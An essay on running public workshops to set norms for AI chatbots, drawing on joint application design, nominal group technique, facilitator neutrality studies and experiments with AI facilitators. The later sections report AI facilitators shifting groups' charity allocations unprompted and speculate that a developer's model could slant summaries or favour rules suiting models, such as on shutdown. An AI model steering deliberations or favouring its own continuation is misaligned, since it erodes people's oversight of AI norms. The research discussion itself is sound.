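If participants learn this, they will have a reason to ask for stubborn, talkative agents. The human study suggests that they would also enjoy them, since people who happened to get a less cooperative agent were more favourable towards having one. Eighty percent of the participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

A JAD facilitator can interrupt a supervisor who talks too much. The equivalent for agents would be a limit on the length and number of messages. Anthis and colleagues suggest a "speaking budget" but have not yet tested it. A limit would not remove the differences between models, so if people brought their own agents, those who could afford a better one might get more of what they wanted.

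### Public consultation in 2026

OpenAI still says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in ways to collect public feedback, including collective alignment. Outside the companies, Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation on AI. In September 2026 it was working on how to design the assemblies. It addresses how governments and communities should govern AI, a broader subject than how a particular model should answer a question.

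Jessica Dai, who ran a small conference on public feedback at Berkeley in August 2026, proposes asking people about their experiences with AI instead. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) argues that members of the public have important things to say about these experiences, and that researchers could use them to evaluate AI systems. This would make a lay participant more like the nurse in a JAD session. The participant may have no settled view on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, but she can report what happened when she asked one about her chest pain.

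## Does spending days building a team improve what a group decides?

Unlike people who answer a survey about AI at home, JAD participants have to get along with one another. Practitioners believe that a group needs time to become a team before it can design anything well. In the usual account, a first workshop should last at least three days. Participants spend most of the first day getting comfortable with their roles, with one another and with the setting. They develop a common language on the second day, and everyone works productively on the problem only on the third. Later workshops can be shorter, but the group still needs one to three hours to get back to where it was.

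This account, in print by 1990, comes from consultants who ran such workshops. Their experience is some evidence, but nobody seems to have measured the effect, for example by giving some groups two days to get acquainted and others none. Carmel and colleagues describe JAD's theoretical basis as minimal, although its inventors borrowed from the study of group dynamics.

Companies did not always follow the timetable either. The five conventional sessions in the 1992 field study by Carmel and colleagues involved two to eight hours of work, and all five groups still resolved at least some of their conflicts. The participants may have needed less time because they worked for the same organisation and already knew one another.

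If the practitioners are right, 20 of the 30 working days that ten hospital employees give to a three-day workshop would go mainly on building a team. That time, the first two days of the workshop, is not wasted, since people presumably learn to understand each other by talking about admissions. But an organiser who wants to copy this for an AI workshop should know what the time is meant to achieve.

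### What people gain from knowing one another

One gain is a shared vocabulary. A nurse may use "discharge" to mean that the patient has left the bed, while a billing clerk may use it to mean that the visit is closed and the invoice can go out. The two could agree on a rule about discharges but understand it differently, and it might take a day of working through examples before anyone notices.

Another is trust. The consultancy EBG Consulting describes software projects in which people lied, held back information or gave vague answers, often because of rivalries or because their own goals conflicted with the organisation's. It attributes these failures to a lack of trust. Part of its remedy is "contractual trust", in which everyone understands the goals and roles and expects the others to look out for their interests. A clerk who suspects that she will lose her job because of the new screen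 has little reason to tell the nurses which fields she could do without.

Familiarity could also make people more willing to admit what they don't know. A nurse who has typed 999 into the policy box for years may not know what happens to the number afterwards. She might ask a clerk she had lunch with yesterday, but not a room full of strangers.

All of this is plausible, but none of it obviously takes two days. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a 90-minute company workshop on the European Union's AI Act in which an opening presentation supplied the shared vocabulary. However, the eight participants were colleagues, and the presenter brought a list of 14 requirements, so the group had less to define for itself.

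In the PolicyPad sessions, the written standards for the draft had some of the same effect. One participant told Feng and colleagues that the standards ensured "we're on the same page about the purpose of the policy." Two groups added a standard that the text should explain technical or legal terms.

### What can go wrong in a team

Duggan and Thachenkary sort the problems of JAD groups by the pressure that causes them. The hospital examples here are invented.

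| Pressure | What can happen | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance pressure, from powerful people or the fear of looking foolish | People keep quiet, follow an influential person's digressions, or let that person take over | A clerk has an objection to the draft screen but drops it when her supervisor praises the screen |
| Peer pressure, from the wish to stay on good terms | Groupthink, agreement that nobody means, too much socialising | Everyone accepts an extra confirmation box because each person thinks the others want it |
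| Time pressure | Information overload, solutions without a diagnosis, promises that nobody can keep | The group promises the screen by spring without asking the programmers |

In groupthink, a group cares so much about harmony that it shuts out information that might disturb that harmony. The confirmation box is an example of the Abilene paradox, in which a group does something its members do not want. The name comes from a story about a family who took a long, hot drive to Abilene, Texas, for a dinner none of them had wanted.

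Getting to know one another should affect these pressures differently. It might make the clerk less afraid of looking foolish, but she will still report to her supervisor after the workshop. It could make peer pressure worse, because people who have come to like each other have more to lose by spoiling the mood. Unless the workshop gets longer, every hour spent building the team adds to the time pressure.

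One of the two researchers watched a four-day JAD workshop at a multinational pharmaceutical company that was replacing its inventory system. By the practitioners' timetable, four days was long enough for the group to become a team and then benefit from it for a day or more. Yet almost all the problems of conformance and peer pressure appeared. Some participants became spectators. In one session, an executive stopped in for a couple of hours and people gave way to the executive's wishes. After long debates, the group was more willing to accept any compromise that restored harmony.

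This is one observer's account of one workshop, and Duggan and Thachenkary do not say when in the four days most of these incidents happened, so some may have come before the group had settled down. Still, the account suggests that spending several days together does not eliminate deference.

### Writing first and voting in secret

Their remedy is the nominal group technique (NGT), in which people spend part of the meeting working side by side without talking, as a group in name only. KBManage's *Nominal Group Technique* credits it to Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson (1975), who described uses both inside organisations and for gathering the views of experts or citizens. It could settle the hospital's question of what staff must enter before they can save a record:

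1. **Write.** Everyone silently writes down ideas for a fixed time. A junior clerk writes "policy number, or a reason why it is missing".
2. **Share in turn.** The facilitator goes round the room and records one idea from each person until there are none left. Anyone with nothing to add can pass.
3. **Discuss.** The group clarifies the ideas and combines those that overlap.
4. **Vote.** Everyone rates and ranks the ideas, then votes by secret ballot.

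The group can repeat the last two steps if necessary, and the vote decides the matter.

In an ordinary discussion, the junior clerk might have kept her idea to herself after hearing her supervisor demand a mandatory policy number. With NGT, she writes it down before the supervisor speaks. The supervisor can criticise it during the discussion but can't see how she votes. Even with a secret ballot, the nurses can still outvote the clerks.

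Recent projects have adapted the technique. *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) combines it with Planning Poker, in which programmers estimate the size of a task by turning over cards at the same time. Participants choose their answers privately, reveal them together and then explain them in turn. Nobody can copy a colleague's answer, but everyone sees it afterwards, so a junior employee may have to defend a vote that her manager dislikes. The paper also says managers should stay out of the room.

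Some Scandinavian participatory designers likewise prefer workshops of people at a similar level. This is harder in JAD, which needs people with the authority to make decisions.

Another variation lets participants learn from each other before they decide. *Probing Experts' Perspectives on AI-Assisted Public Speaking Training* (2025) describes workshops in which experts wrote down ideas for a training system for five minutes and then presented them. In one workshop, they had another 20 minutes to write a final proposal, which could borrow from their colleagues' ideas, before they voted.

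### Tests of the technique

Duggan and Thachenkary first tried NGT on 32 undergraduates in eight groups of four. Each group had 135 minutes to specify the requirements for a model to analyse profitability. Four students served as facilitators, and each ran one ordinary JAD session and one that added NGT. Three instructors compared the results with a known ideal solution.

The NGT groups scored higher for overall quality, but the difference was not statistically significant. They produced significantly more original features and significantly more irrelevant ones. This makes sense if NGT mainly gets people to share ideas they would otherwise have kept to themselves, since some of those ideas will be bad and someone will still have to sort them.

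The pilot was too small to settle much, and it had two other weaknesses. The facilitators chose which kind of session to run first, and they generally got better results in their second session, whichever method they used. The task also aroused little passion. Classmates designing a profitability model have no boss in the room and no department to defend, so the pilot mostly left out the problems that NGT is supposed to solve.

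*Supporting the JAD Facilitator with the Nominal Group Technique* (Duggan and Thachenkary, 2005) describes a later laboratory experiment that again compared JAD with and without NGT. This time the groups that used NGT appeared to do better in the areas tested. They also seemed able to get excellent results even when the facilitator was less skilled, which matters because good facilitators are scarce. But a laboratory cannot easily reproduce the presence of an executive whose opinion affects people's careers.

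The pharmaceutical workshop did include real executives. Its facilitator used NGT about 15% of the time, typically when a discussion was dragging on or heading for a poor decision. Some people still dominated the discussion and others stayed out of it, but the ranking and voting seemed to partly make up for this. The vote once went against a manager's preference, with no immediate sign of recriminations. Because the facilitator turned to NGT when things were going badly, some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The observer was also recommending the technique, so the account may be biased in its favour.

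Participants also got started faster in the NGT segments. In the ordinary segments, they first had to work out how to approach the problem and what criteria to use, whereas NGT gave them a procedure to follow at once. If a JAD group spends part of its first day working out how to work, a fixed procedure could save some of that time.

Practising facilitators who tried NGT at a conference raised a good objection. One argued that a JAD group goes through "forming, storming, norming, and performing", a common description of how teams develop, in which people get acquainted, fight, agree on how to behave, and get the work done. The facilitator's argument was that this builds rapport, which makes people committed to the result, and that compulsory turns and secret votes might not have the same effect. Another thought that the social side of JAD helps people to be creative.

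Duggan and Thachenkary reply that they want to add NGT to JAD, not replace JAD. That is fair, but it leaves the facilitators' claim untested. All of these studies compare ways of running a meeting, and none varies how long people have known each other. They can therefore show that structure may help, but not whether the two days of team-building help.

### Strangers for ninety minutes

AI workshops rarely give participants much time to get to know each other. The workshop plan in *Making the Right Thing* (2025), which is about choosing ideas for AI products, allows 20 minutes for participants to introduce themselves, build rapport and hear the goals. They then rate three ideas individually before the group discusses them. The PolicyPad sessions allowed five minutes for all introductions.

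If the practitioners' timetable is right, these groups finish before their members are comfortable. Even the OpenAI series would have made little progress, because a group that needs one to three hours to recover its team spirit would spend most or all of each 60- to 90-minute meeting doing so. Yet the experts found the work productive and settled most disagreements quickly. Either such groups don't need that time, or quick agreement is a poor sign that a group is working well.

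Both explanations have some support. Half of the eight PolicyPad groups included people who already knew each other professionally, and Feng and colleagues saw no effect on the discussions or the rules. But this was an impression rather than a measurement, there were only four groups of each kind, and knowing a colleague is different from having spent two days working on a problem together.

But the PolicyPad participants also rarely challenged one another, so their agreement may have been only politeness. In the four-stage description, these groups never reached the fighting stage. An advocate of team-building could say that they needed another day, but a critic could reply that another day might have made them friends and even less inclined to argue. It's unclear from the sessions which view is right, because polite strangers and people engaged in groupthink look much the same to an observer.

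### Seven minutes of preparation

Better evidence comes from an experiment that prepared people individually instead of building a team. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, recruited Americans to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. The analysis covers 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. The discussions were anonymous and in writing, so these groups were very different from a JAD team.

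Everyone first read a short, neutral introduction to the policy. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- **AI-guided reflection:** A chatbot asked them about their views, about what they knew and what they were only assuming, and about how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind.
- **Unaided reflection:** They answered similar questions in writing, on their own.
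- **No reflection:** They watched an unrelated video.

A language model scored each relevant message in the discussions on seven aspects, including how well people justified their opinions, whether they respected counterarguments and whether they tried to build consensus. The groups that had reflected with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, a small to moderate effect. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected unaided.

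The benefit appeared in groups whose members started on opposite sides (0.38 standard deviations) but not in one-sided groups. But only 88 groups were one-sided, and about three quarters of those discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

Unaided reflection did not detectably improve the discussions. This result may not apply to NGT, which also begins with silent writing, because NGT participants write down ideas for a list. The people in this study were examining their own opinions, and the researchers did not count ideas.

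The people who wrote alone also rated their understanding of the policy lower than the others rated theirs. They had apparently noticed how little they knew, but this did not lead to a better discussion. If a team benefits when its members admit ignorance, they probably have to do it out loud, so that someone else can explain what they don't know.

The scores may be biased because Li and colleagues used the same model, Gemma 4, both to guide the reflection and to judge the discussions. It could have favoured the kind of reasoning it had just encouraged. They compared its scores with those of a different Google model, checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, and found the scores reliable. Bias is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect.

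A larger limitation is that the groups only discussed a policy and did not have to decide anything. A group can give reasons, respect objections and still write a bad rule about chest pain, so the trial shows that preparation improves discussion, but not that it improves decisions. Even so, there is better evidence for seven minutes of preparation with a chatbot than for two days of getting acquainted. An organiser with three days of people's time would probably do better to spend most of it on more scenarios or on several separate groups.

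### When agreement is not the goal

A hospital can use only one admissions screen, so it helps if the nurses and clerks move closer to agreement. An AI developer consulting a panel of the public may instead want to know how divided people are. If people are deeply divided over whether a chatbot should write jokes about a religion, a friendly panel that reports a single view after three days would mislead the developer.

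Both JAD and participatory design try to build cohesion, but not everyone considers it a benefit. Carmel and colleagues report that Pelle Ehn, a Scandinavian advocate of participatory design, saw the American idea of the team as a poor compromise that takes from workers and gives them nothing in return. A panel could be in a similar position if goodwill among its members and towards the company's staff makes them slower to object, and the company then presents the result as public approval.

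Discussion itself also reduces disagreement. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the gap between a group's two most extreme members narrowed under all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, it shrank by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after unaided reflection and 0.56 after reflection with the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have prepared people to build a deeper consensus. They could be right, since people gave these ratings in a survey rather than in front of their group and so had little reason to pretend, and deliberation is partly meant to change minds through good reasons. But a developer who saw only the final ratings would underestimate how far apart people were at the start.

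The two uses of a group need different records. If the sponsor wants a text that the participants will support, as in JAD, a single agreed document may be enough. If it wants to know what the public thinks, it should collect private judgements before people meet and again after they have talked, and keep both sets. NGT already includes a secret vote, so the second set takes almost no extra work if the organisers report how the votes split and not only which option won.

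## Can a facilitator be neutral about how an AI system should behave?

A secret ballot can protect a junior clerk from her supervisor, but the facilitator still decides when to vote and what to vote on. Joint application design (JAD) therefore asks for a neutral facilitator. "Neutral" can mean that the facilitator takes no side in the dispute, adds no content of her own, or has no stake in the outcome.

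Being impartial between participants and having no stake in the outcome do not always go together. A consultant whose firm sells barcode scanners could be fair to the hospital's nurses and clerks while hoping they choose a design with scanners. A retired nurse might gain nothing from any design but still sympathise with the nurses.

JAD's main rule on neutrality is that the facilitator should come from neither the technical team nor the user group, as Carmel and colleagues describe. Professional facilitators set themselves a broader standard. Under Roger Schwarz's definition, quoted by Eastern Kentucky University, a facilitator is acceptable to every member of the group, is "substantively neutral", and has no authority over the substance of a decision. The University of North Carolina's *Facilitator, Recorder, and Timekeeper Roles* recommends someone with no stake in the issues, because this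 helps to build trust. In the International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics*, facilitators promise "impartiality toward content" but accept that anything they do may affect the process.

### What JAD facilitators did in practice

The 1992 field study of eleven sessions shows how far JAD facilitators were from merely keeping time. Carmel and colleagues interviewed key people before and after each session, gave participants a questionnaire, and noted at fixed intervals who was speaking. They got usable figures for four of the five traditional sessions:

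| Session | Facilitator | Users | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| City government, first session | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| City government, second session | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| School district | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Aerospace company | 31% | 38% | 31% |

In the first of these, the facilitator took up more than twice as much time as the three users together. Some of that time may have gone on explaining the agenda or reading back decisions, so the figure does not prove that the facilitator shaped the design. But Carmel and colleagues also describe typical JAD facilitation as highly interventionist, and sum up how meetings are controlled as "Facilitated, not democratic". In their account, the facilitator is the focus of the meeting, interrupts people and controls the conversation.

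They also list the facilitator as having a stake in the outcome, but do not explain why. A JAD facilitator may spend several days preparing and is responsible for the follow-up, so she will presumably look bad if the group goes home without a usable design. She therefore has a reason to want an agreement, though not any particular one, and could be too quick to accept a weak compromise.

In the six computer-supported sessions, participants used GroupSystems, software from the University of Arizona, where two of the three researchers worked. Traditionally, facilitators who use it intervene much less and have almost no stake in the outcome. Users took up 64% of the time on average, compared with 44% in the traditional sessions. However, nearly all of the 64% was time at the keyboard. The researchers assumed that everyone participated equally during this time, but a few people could have written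 most of the comments.

Questionnaire respondents also rated participation as slightly more equal with the software. On a scale where 1 meant very equal, the average was 3.08 with the software and 3.38 without it. No difference in the questionnaires was statistically significant.

Less intervention may also have left more conflicts unresolved. Two of the computer-supported sessions settled almost none of their conflicts. One had 21 users and little more than two hours of working time, so its result is unsurprising, but the other had 11 users and 17 hours. Carmel and colleagues observed that facilitators in the computer-supported sessions tended to overlook or neglect conflicts.

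Eleven sessions are too few to show how much of this was due to the software. IBM also funded the study, though the findings were not especially flattering to either method. The study is mainly useful here as a description, and it suggests that a facilitator who gets nurses and clerks to settle their differences in a few days is fair to both sides but very active, and wants the workshop to succeed.

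### A workshop about a lonely user

An active facilitator can do only limited harm at the hospital. If she persuades the group to accept a badly designed screen, the nurses will find out the first time they use it. A moral norm can't be tested this way, because people who watch a chatbot follow it may still disagree about whether the chatbot behaved well.

Suppose a company asks 20 people whether its chatbot should encourage lonely users to keep talking to it. The company earns more if they do. Before anyone arrives, the organisers have to make several choices, each of which could favour an answer:

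| Choice | Could favour more encouragement | Could favour less |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A widower with nobody to talk to in the evenings | A 15-year-old who has stopped seeing her friends |
| Background material | A talk about the health effects of loneliness | A talk about people who became dependent on chatbots |
| First question | "Should adults be free to choose their own company?" | "Should a company profit from loneliness?" |
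| Summary | "Most people wanted users to decide, with safeguards." | "Most people were worried about dependence." |

Everything in the table could be true, and both summaries could describe the same discussion. A facilitator who says nothing about chatbots can therefore still run a slanted workshop if somebody else chose the scenario and wrote the questions.

The developer often organises the workshop. In OpenAI's workshops with mental-health experts, the facilitators came from OpenAI or the research team. This helps because someone from the company can explain what a model can do, and Feng and colleagues do not report that any facilitator pushed for an answer. But under JAD's rules, a member of the technical team should not run the session. A developer also has a stake in which norm the group chooses, whereas the hospital's facilitator mainly needs the group to finish.

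### How far a moderator can move a group

A small amount of intervention can change votes. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) tested this on 107 students in a politics course at Yale. The students, who did not know they were in an experiment, discussed the course requirements in 24 small groups and then voted by secret ballot. The result was binding on the whole class.

Some moderators read out three neutral statements during the 15-minute discussion. Others read out three statements favouring one option, and nodded or shook their heads when students spoke. They could do nothing else to influence the group, and some complained afterwards that the script had paralysed them.

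With neutral moderators, 17% of the students voted to write one short paper and one long one, and the rest preferred three short papers. When the moderator argued for the long paper, support for it rose by about 20 percentage points. In a second discussion, about exams, a moderator who argued for the unpopular option reduced support for the popular one by about the same amount. Arguing for the already popular option had a smaller or less certain effect, partly because few students were left to persuade.

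Spada and Vreeland analysed the students as separate observations, although students in the same group heard the same moderator and one another, so the exact figures are less certain than they look. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the moderator's arguments from the effect of knowing what the moderator wanted.

Another result is a bigger problem for neutrality, because it suggests that a rule about taking turns may change which option wins, even though the rule adds no content and is not designed to favour either option. Some groups had a strict rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. In the first discussion, this rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator said. It had no clear effect in the second. The change could be an improvement if the minority had good arguments that the group would otherwise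 have missed, but the organiser should not assume that a fair procedure has no effect on the result.

These students already had views about their own coursework. Deliberation changes people's opinions less when they are well informed and the issue is prominent, according to earlier research that Spada and Vreeland review. Lay participants who have never thought about how a chatbot should treat a lonely user may be easier to influence.

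Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied public meetings from a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African country. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to meetings at random, so any consistent difference between the leaders' meetings was probably due to the leaders. On many questions, the leader's identity accounted for more than a third of the variation in the results.

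The leaders also reported their groups' conclusions. Surveys of people's private opinions found almost no significant shifts in any particular direction, so part of the leaders' influence may have been on the reports rather than on what people thought. A JAD group can catch this kind of influence when it reviews the scribe's record.

### Defences from public deliberation

Organisers of public deliberation can limit this influence by giving people balanced briefings, letting them question experts who disagree, having an independent body run the event, and publishing the materials. The best evidence that some of these measures work comes from Tanzania, where Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss what to do with the income from a large natural gas discovery.

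The participants spent two days in groups of about 15. They received balanced briefings and questioned panels of experts. The facilitators encouraged people to speak but were not supposed to express any opinion. Nobody asked the groups to vote or reach a consensus, and participants gave their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire.

As in São Tomé, the organisers assigned facilitators at random, but this time participants' opinions did not move towards those of their facilitator. Facilitators' accounts of what their groups thought were not slanted towards their personal views. Groups did not move towards the views of their initial majority, of men, or of richer participants.

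This is encouraging, though one of the researchers, James Fishkin, owns the trademark on the method. Every group also had all of the defences, so we cannot tell from the study which of them mattered.

More importantly, comparing facilitators would not reveal a bias that all the groups shared, and every group had the same briefings and experts. After the deliberation, support for giving gas revenue directly to households fell sharply, which brought participants closer to the opinion of Tanzania's policy elite. Participants may have heard good arguments against these payments, or the experts on one side may have been more persuasive. Watching an informational video alone did not detectably change people's opinions, but that does not rule out an effect from the panels.

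An AI company could fairly easily copy the confidential questionnaire and the quiet facilitators. Avoiding consensus is harder if the company wants the workshop to produce a text. Someone will have to write it, and the wording of the summary will matter again.

An independent organiser would at least keep the developer out of the room. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Such an organiser would not earn more money if lonely people talked to a chatbot for longer, although it would have interests of its own, such as holding more assemblies, and would still rely on the companies for some information about their models.

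Publishing the scenarios, briefings and questions would let critics notice that every lonely user in the workshop was a widower, but none of these studies tests whether publication makes organisers more careful. A more direct check is to give half the groups the widower scenario and the other half the teenager scenario, and assign facilitators at random, as in Tanzania. If the two halves write different rules, the organiser will know that the choice of scenario mattered.

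### The Habermas Machine

Another possible defence is to replace the human mediator with an AI model, which has no career to protect and does not get tired. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants. It works as follows:

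1. Each person in a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes several possible statements of what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank these statements. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and selects a winner.
4. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new ones.

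The participants also ranked some of the statements themselves, but they never talked to one another.

They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* puts it at 56% of cases and reports that the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position.

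In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain where values enter this apparently neutral procedure. The designers could choose a different rule for combining the rankings. Experiments with an earlier version of the system used rules that ranged from counting everyone equally to considering only the person who disagreed most. The second model may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence even under a fair voting rule.

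The original machine at first weighted the majority and minority in proportion to their size, but it overweighted the minority after people had written their criticisms. Some organisers might welcome this, for example if the minority were the people most affected, but they should choose it openly rather than get it as a side effect.

Others object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that searching for the statement with the most support may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the system's target, training data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. These objections matter most to a developer who wants to know how divided people are.

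### AI facilitators in live discussions

Later experiments put a model into the discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator got groups to share more information without lengthening the discussion, and it was better than a human facilitator at drawing out and summarising what people knew. The increase in shared information was modest compared with how much information the groups had.

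Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a larger benefit. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each person had some information the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. An AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. It wrote to the whole group in one version and to each member privately in another.

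All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups with either version (56.5%), compared with 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%). The model did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not have steered people towards the right answer on purpose.

This is close to what a JAD facilitator does when a nurse and a clerk each know half of a problem. It is less relevant to a dispute about values, because the three people in each group earned a bonus for agreeing on the best candidate, so they wanted the same thing, and there was a correct answer. The facilitator also made unanimous votes much more likely, which helps when everyone is looking for the best candidate. On a moral question, unanimity could mean that somebody gave in.

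When there is no correct answer, an AI facilitator can change the result without anyone noticing. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real money, $7,200 in total, among charities. Each discussion lasted up to five minutes. The larger study compared discussions with no facilitator, with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and with one that followed a list of principles for good discussion.

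The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but they changed where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when they had the facilitator with principles, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised. Nobody had told the models to disfavour this charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think the shift happened partly because the models repeated unusual proposals in their summaries, which made those proposals seem more legitimate.

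This part of the analysis was exploratory, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact figures. If the explanation is right, a facilitator can steer a group without taking a side, having a stake or adding its own ideas. A more capable model would probably write more accurate summaries, but these models seem to have steered people by repeating what someone had actually said.

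The participants did not seem to mind. They preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the balance between talkative and quiet members did not improve. The models wrote between 48% and 85% of all the words in a discussion, depending on the model and its instructions. By comparison, the busiest JAD facilitator in the 1992 study took up only 66% of the session, although that figure measures time rather than words.

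### A model that helps to write rules for models

These experiments were about hiring, charities and political questions. If the subject is how AI models should behave, an AI facilitator's own training may also have biased it towards a particular answer.

Suppose a group is discussing whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion when a user asks. The company's model, which has learned to avoid giving such opinions, writes the summary. If one participant said, "It should just tell me what it thinks," the model might write "Some participants valued openness" and describe the company's existing policy as the balanced option. It could do this without intending to protect the policy if it had learned from the company what a balanced answer looks like, which is the question the group met to discuss.

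This example is invented, and none of the experiments above measures how often it happens. But models already do similar work, such as writing the values cards and stories in the moral graph or suggesting rules in PolicyPad. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives even deliberate on people's behalf. A model could also conceivably favour rules that suit models, for instance on when people may shut them down. The developer's own model looks like a poor choice under JAD's rule that the facilitator should not come from the technical team, since that team built it.

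Participants in a small workshop can easily check the model's work by comparing the text with what they said. This is much harder with 1,000 people, and Tessler and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a statement based on so many opinions includes some that nobody expressed. They suggest dividing people into groups of ten, finding a common statement for each group, and combining the statements in stages, so that participants can check each stage. They also suggest showing people how the system predicts they would vote and letting them correct the prediction, or having a human facilitator edit the model's drafts.

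Those checks should catch invented opinions, but people who have read only one version might miss a subtle slant in the wording. An organiser could ask models from two companies to summarise the same discussion, have a participant write a third summary, and show the group all three without saying who wrote which. The participant's version matters because the two models may have learned the same habits.

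## Can people say in advance what they want from a system they do not understand?

A participant can usually tell whether a summary matches what she said. She has more trouble knowing whether she described what she would want from the finished system. People in JAD sessions also face this problem, since few of them know how a program works, but it rarely causes much harm there.

The billing clerk at the hospital cannot program, but the programmers only need her to say which fields the form should have. If she forgets a field, a colleague will probably remember it, and if she is wrong about the facts, someone can check them by counting the records or calling the insurers.

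By comparison, an AI company might ask a retired bus driver whether a chatbot should comment when a user mentions drinking every evening. He knows things the engineers may not, such as how it feels to get an unwanted lecture. But he may never have thought about the question, and so have no settled view to report. He may not know whether the chatbot will remember the remark next week, or how well it can tell a joke from a plea for help. And if he decides that it should say nothing, he cannot check whether he is right, since even good research on drinking would not settle how a chatbot ought to behave.

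### Preferences that depend on the question

People often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) summarised two decades of research on this. The research casts doubt on the usual assumption behind surveys that people already have opinions and that a good question will bring them out.

Part of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two questions that should produce the same ranking produce opposite ones. In the best-known experiments, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a poor chance of a large one. But when asked to price each bet, many of them give the higher price to the one they turned down. Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if the order depends on the procedure.

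The same thing could happen in a consultation about AI. Someone might rank a blunt answer above a gentle one when she sees them side by side, but rate the gentle one higher when she sees each answer alone. The developer would then get different norms from the same people depending on whether it asked them to rank answers or rate them.

Bets are artificial, but researchers have had similar trouble with subjects people care about. Economists have used surveys to estimate what the public would pay to protect wetlands, groundwater or forest wildlife. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, list criticisms of these surveys, including that they leave out important information and that the context of a question influences the answers. Much like the bus driver, a person asked to price clean groundwater cares about the subject but has never had to decide anything about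 it.

Evidence that people construct their preferences doesn't prove that they have no real values, or that an organiser could get any answer by choosing the right question. *Values and preferences*, a review of this research, points out that "constructed" has more than one meaning. If it only means that preferences change with context, then all preferences are constructed, because context affects people's goals and goals affect what they prefer. A patient can reasonably want plain facts from a surgeon and comfort from a nurse. An organiser should expect answers to differ between situations, and should worry mainly when they differ between two descriptions of the same situation.

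People can also notice and resolve their own inconsistencies. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums in which selected members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. Participants judged the options intuitively and also with a formal model, which scores each option on several aims and weights the scores by how much each aim matters to the person. The two methods often disagreed. Participants were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so, which a survey that asked each question once would not have allowed.

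### A user who has stopped taking medicine

The same kind of conflict can arise between a principle and a case. Suppose lay participants are writing rules for the hospital's chat assistant. Someone proposes "Respect the user's choices", and everyone agrees within a minute. The facilitator then shows them a scenario. A user writes that he stopped taking his prescribed tablets two weeks ago because they made him dizzy, and asks for a diet that could replace them.

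One participant thinks the rule clearly requires the assistant to suggest a diet, because the man has made his choice. Another says he has not really chosen if he does not know the risks, so the assistant should explain them first. A third wants the assistant to urge him to see his doctor, and admits this is not what she thought she was agreeing to.

The facilitator changes the details. If the tablets were for hay fever, nearly everyone would let the man get on with it. If they were for epilepsy, stopping suddenly could bring on seizures, and some participants who had defended his choice now want the assistant to interrupt him. If they were for a psychiatric illness that can affect a person's judgement, the group is no longer sure whose choice it would be respecting. After an hour, the rule reads:

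> If a user has stopped taking a prescribed medicine, ask which one. Explain any serious danger in stopping it suddenly and say whom to contact. Then answer the user's question, and do not repeat the warning unless the user mentions new symptoms.

The participants probably partly changed their minds and partly found out what they had meant all along, and the text would be the same either way. But the order of the principle and the scenario may have mattered. A group that read about the man with epilepsy first might have started from "Protect the user's health" and then added exceptions for people who want to be left alone. An organiser could test this by giving half the groups the scenario before the principle.

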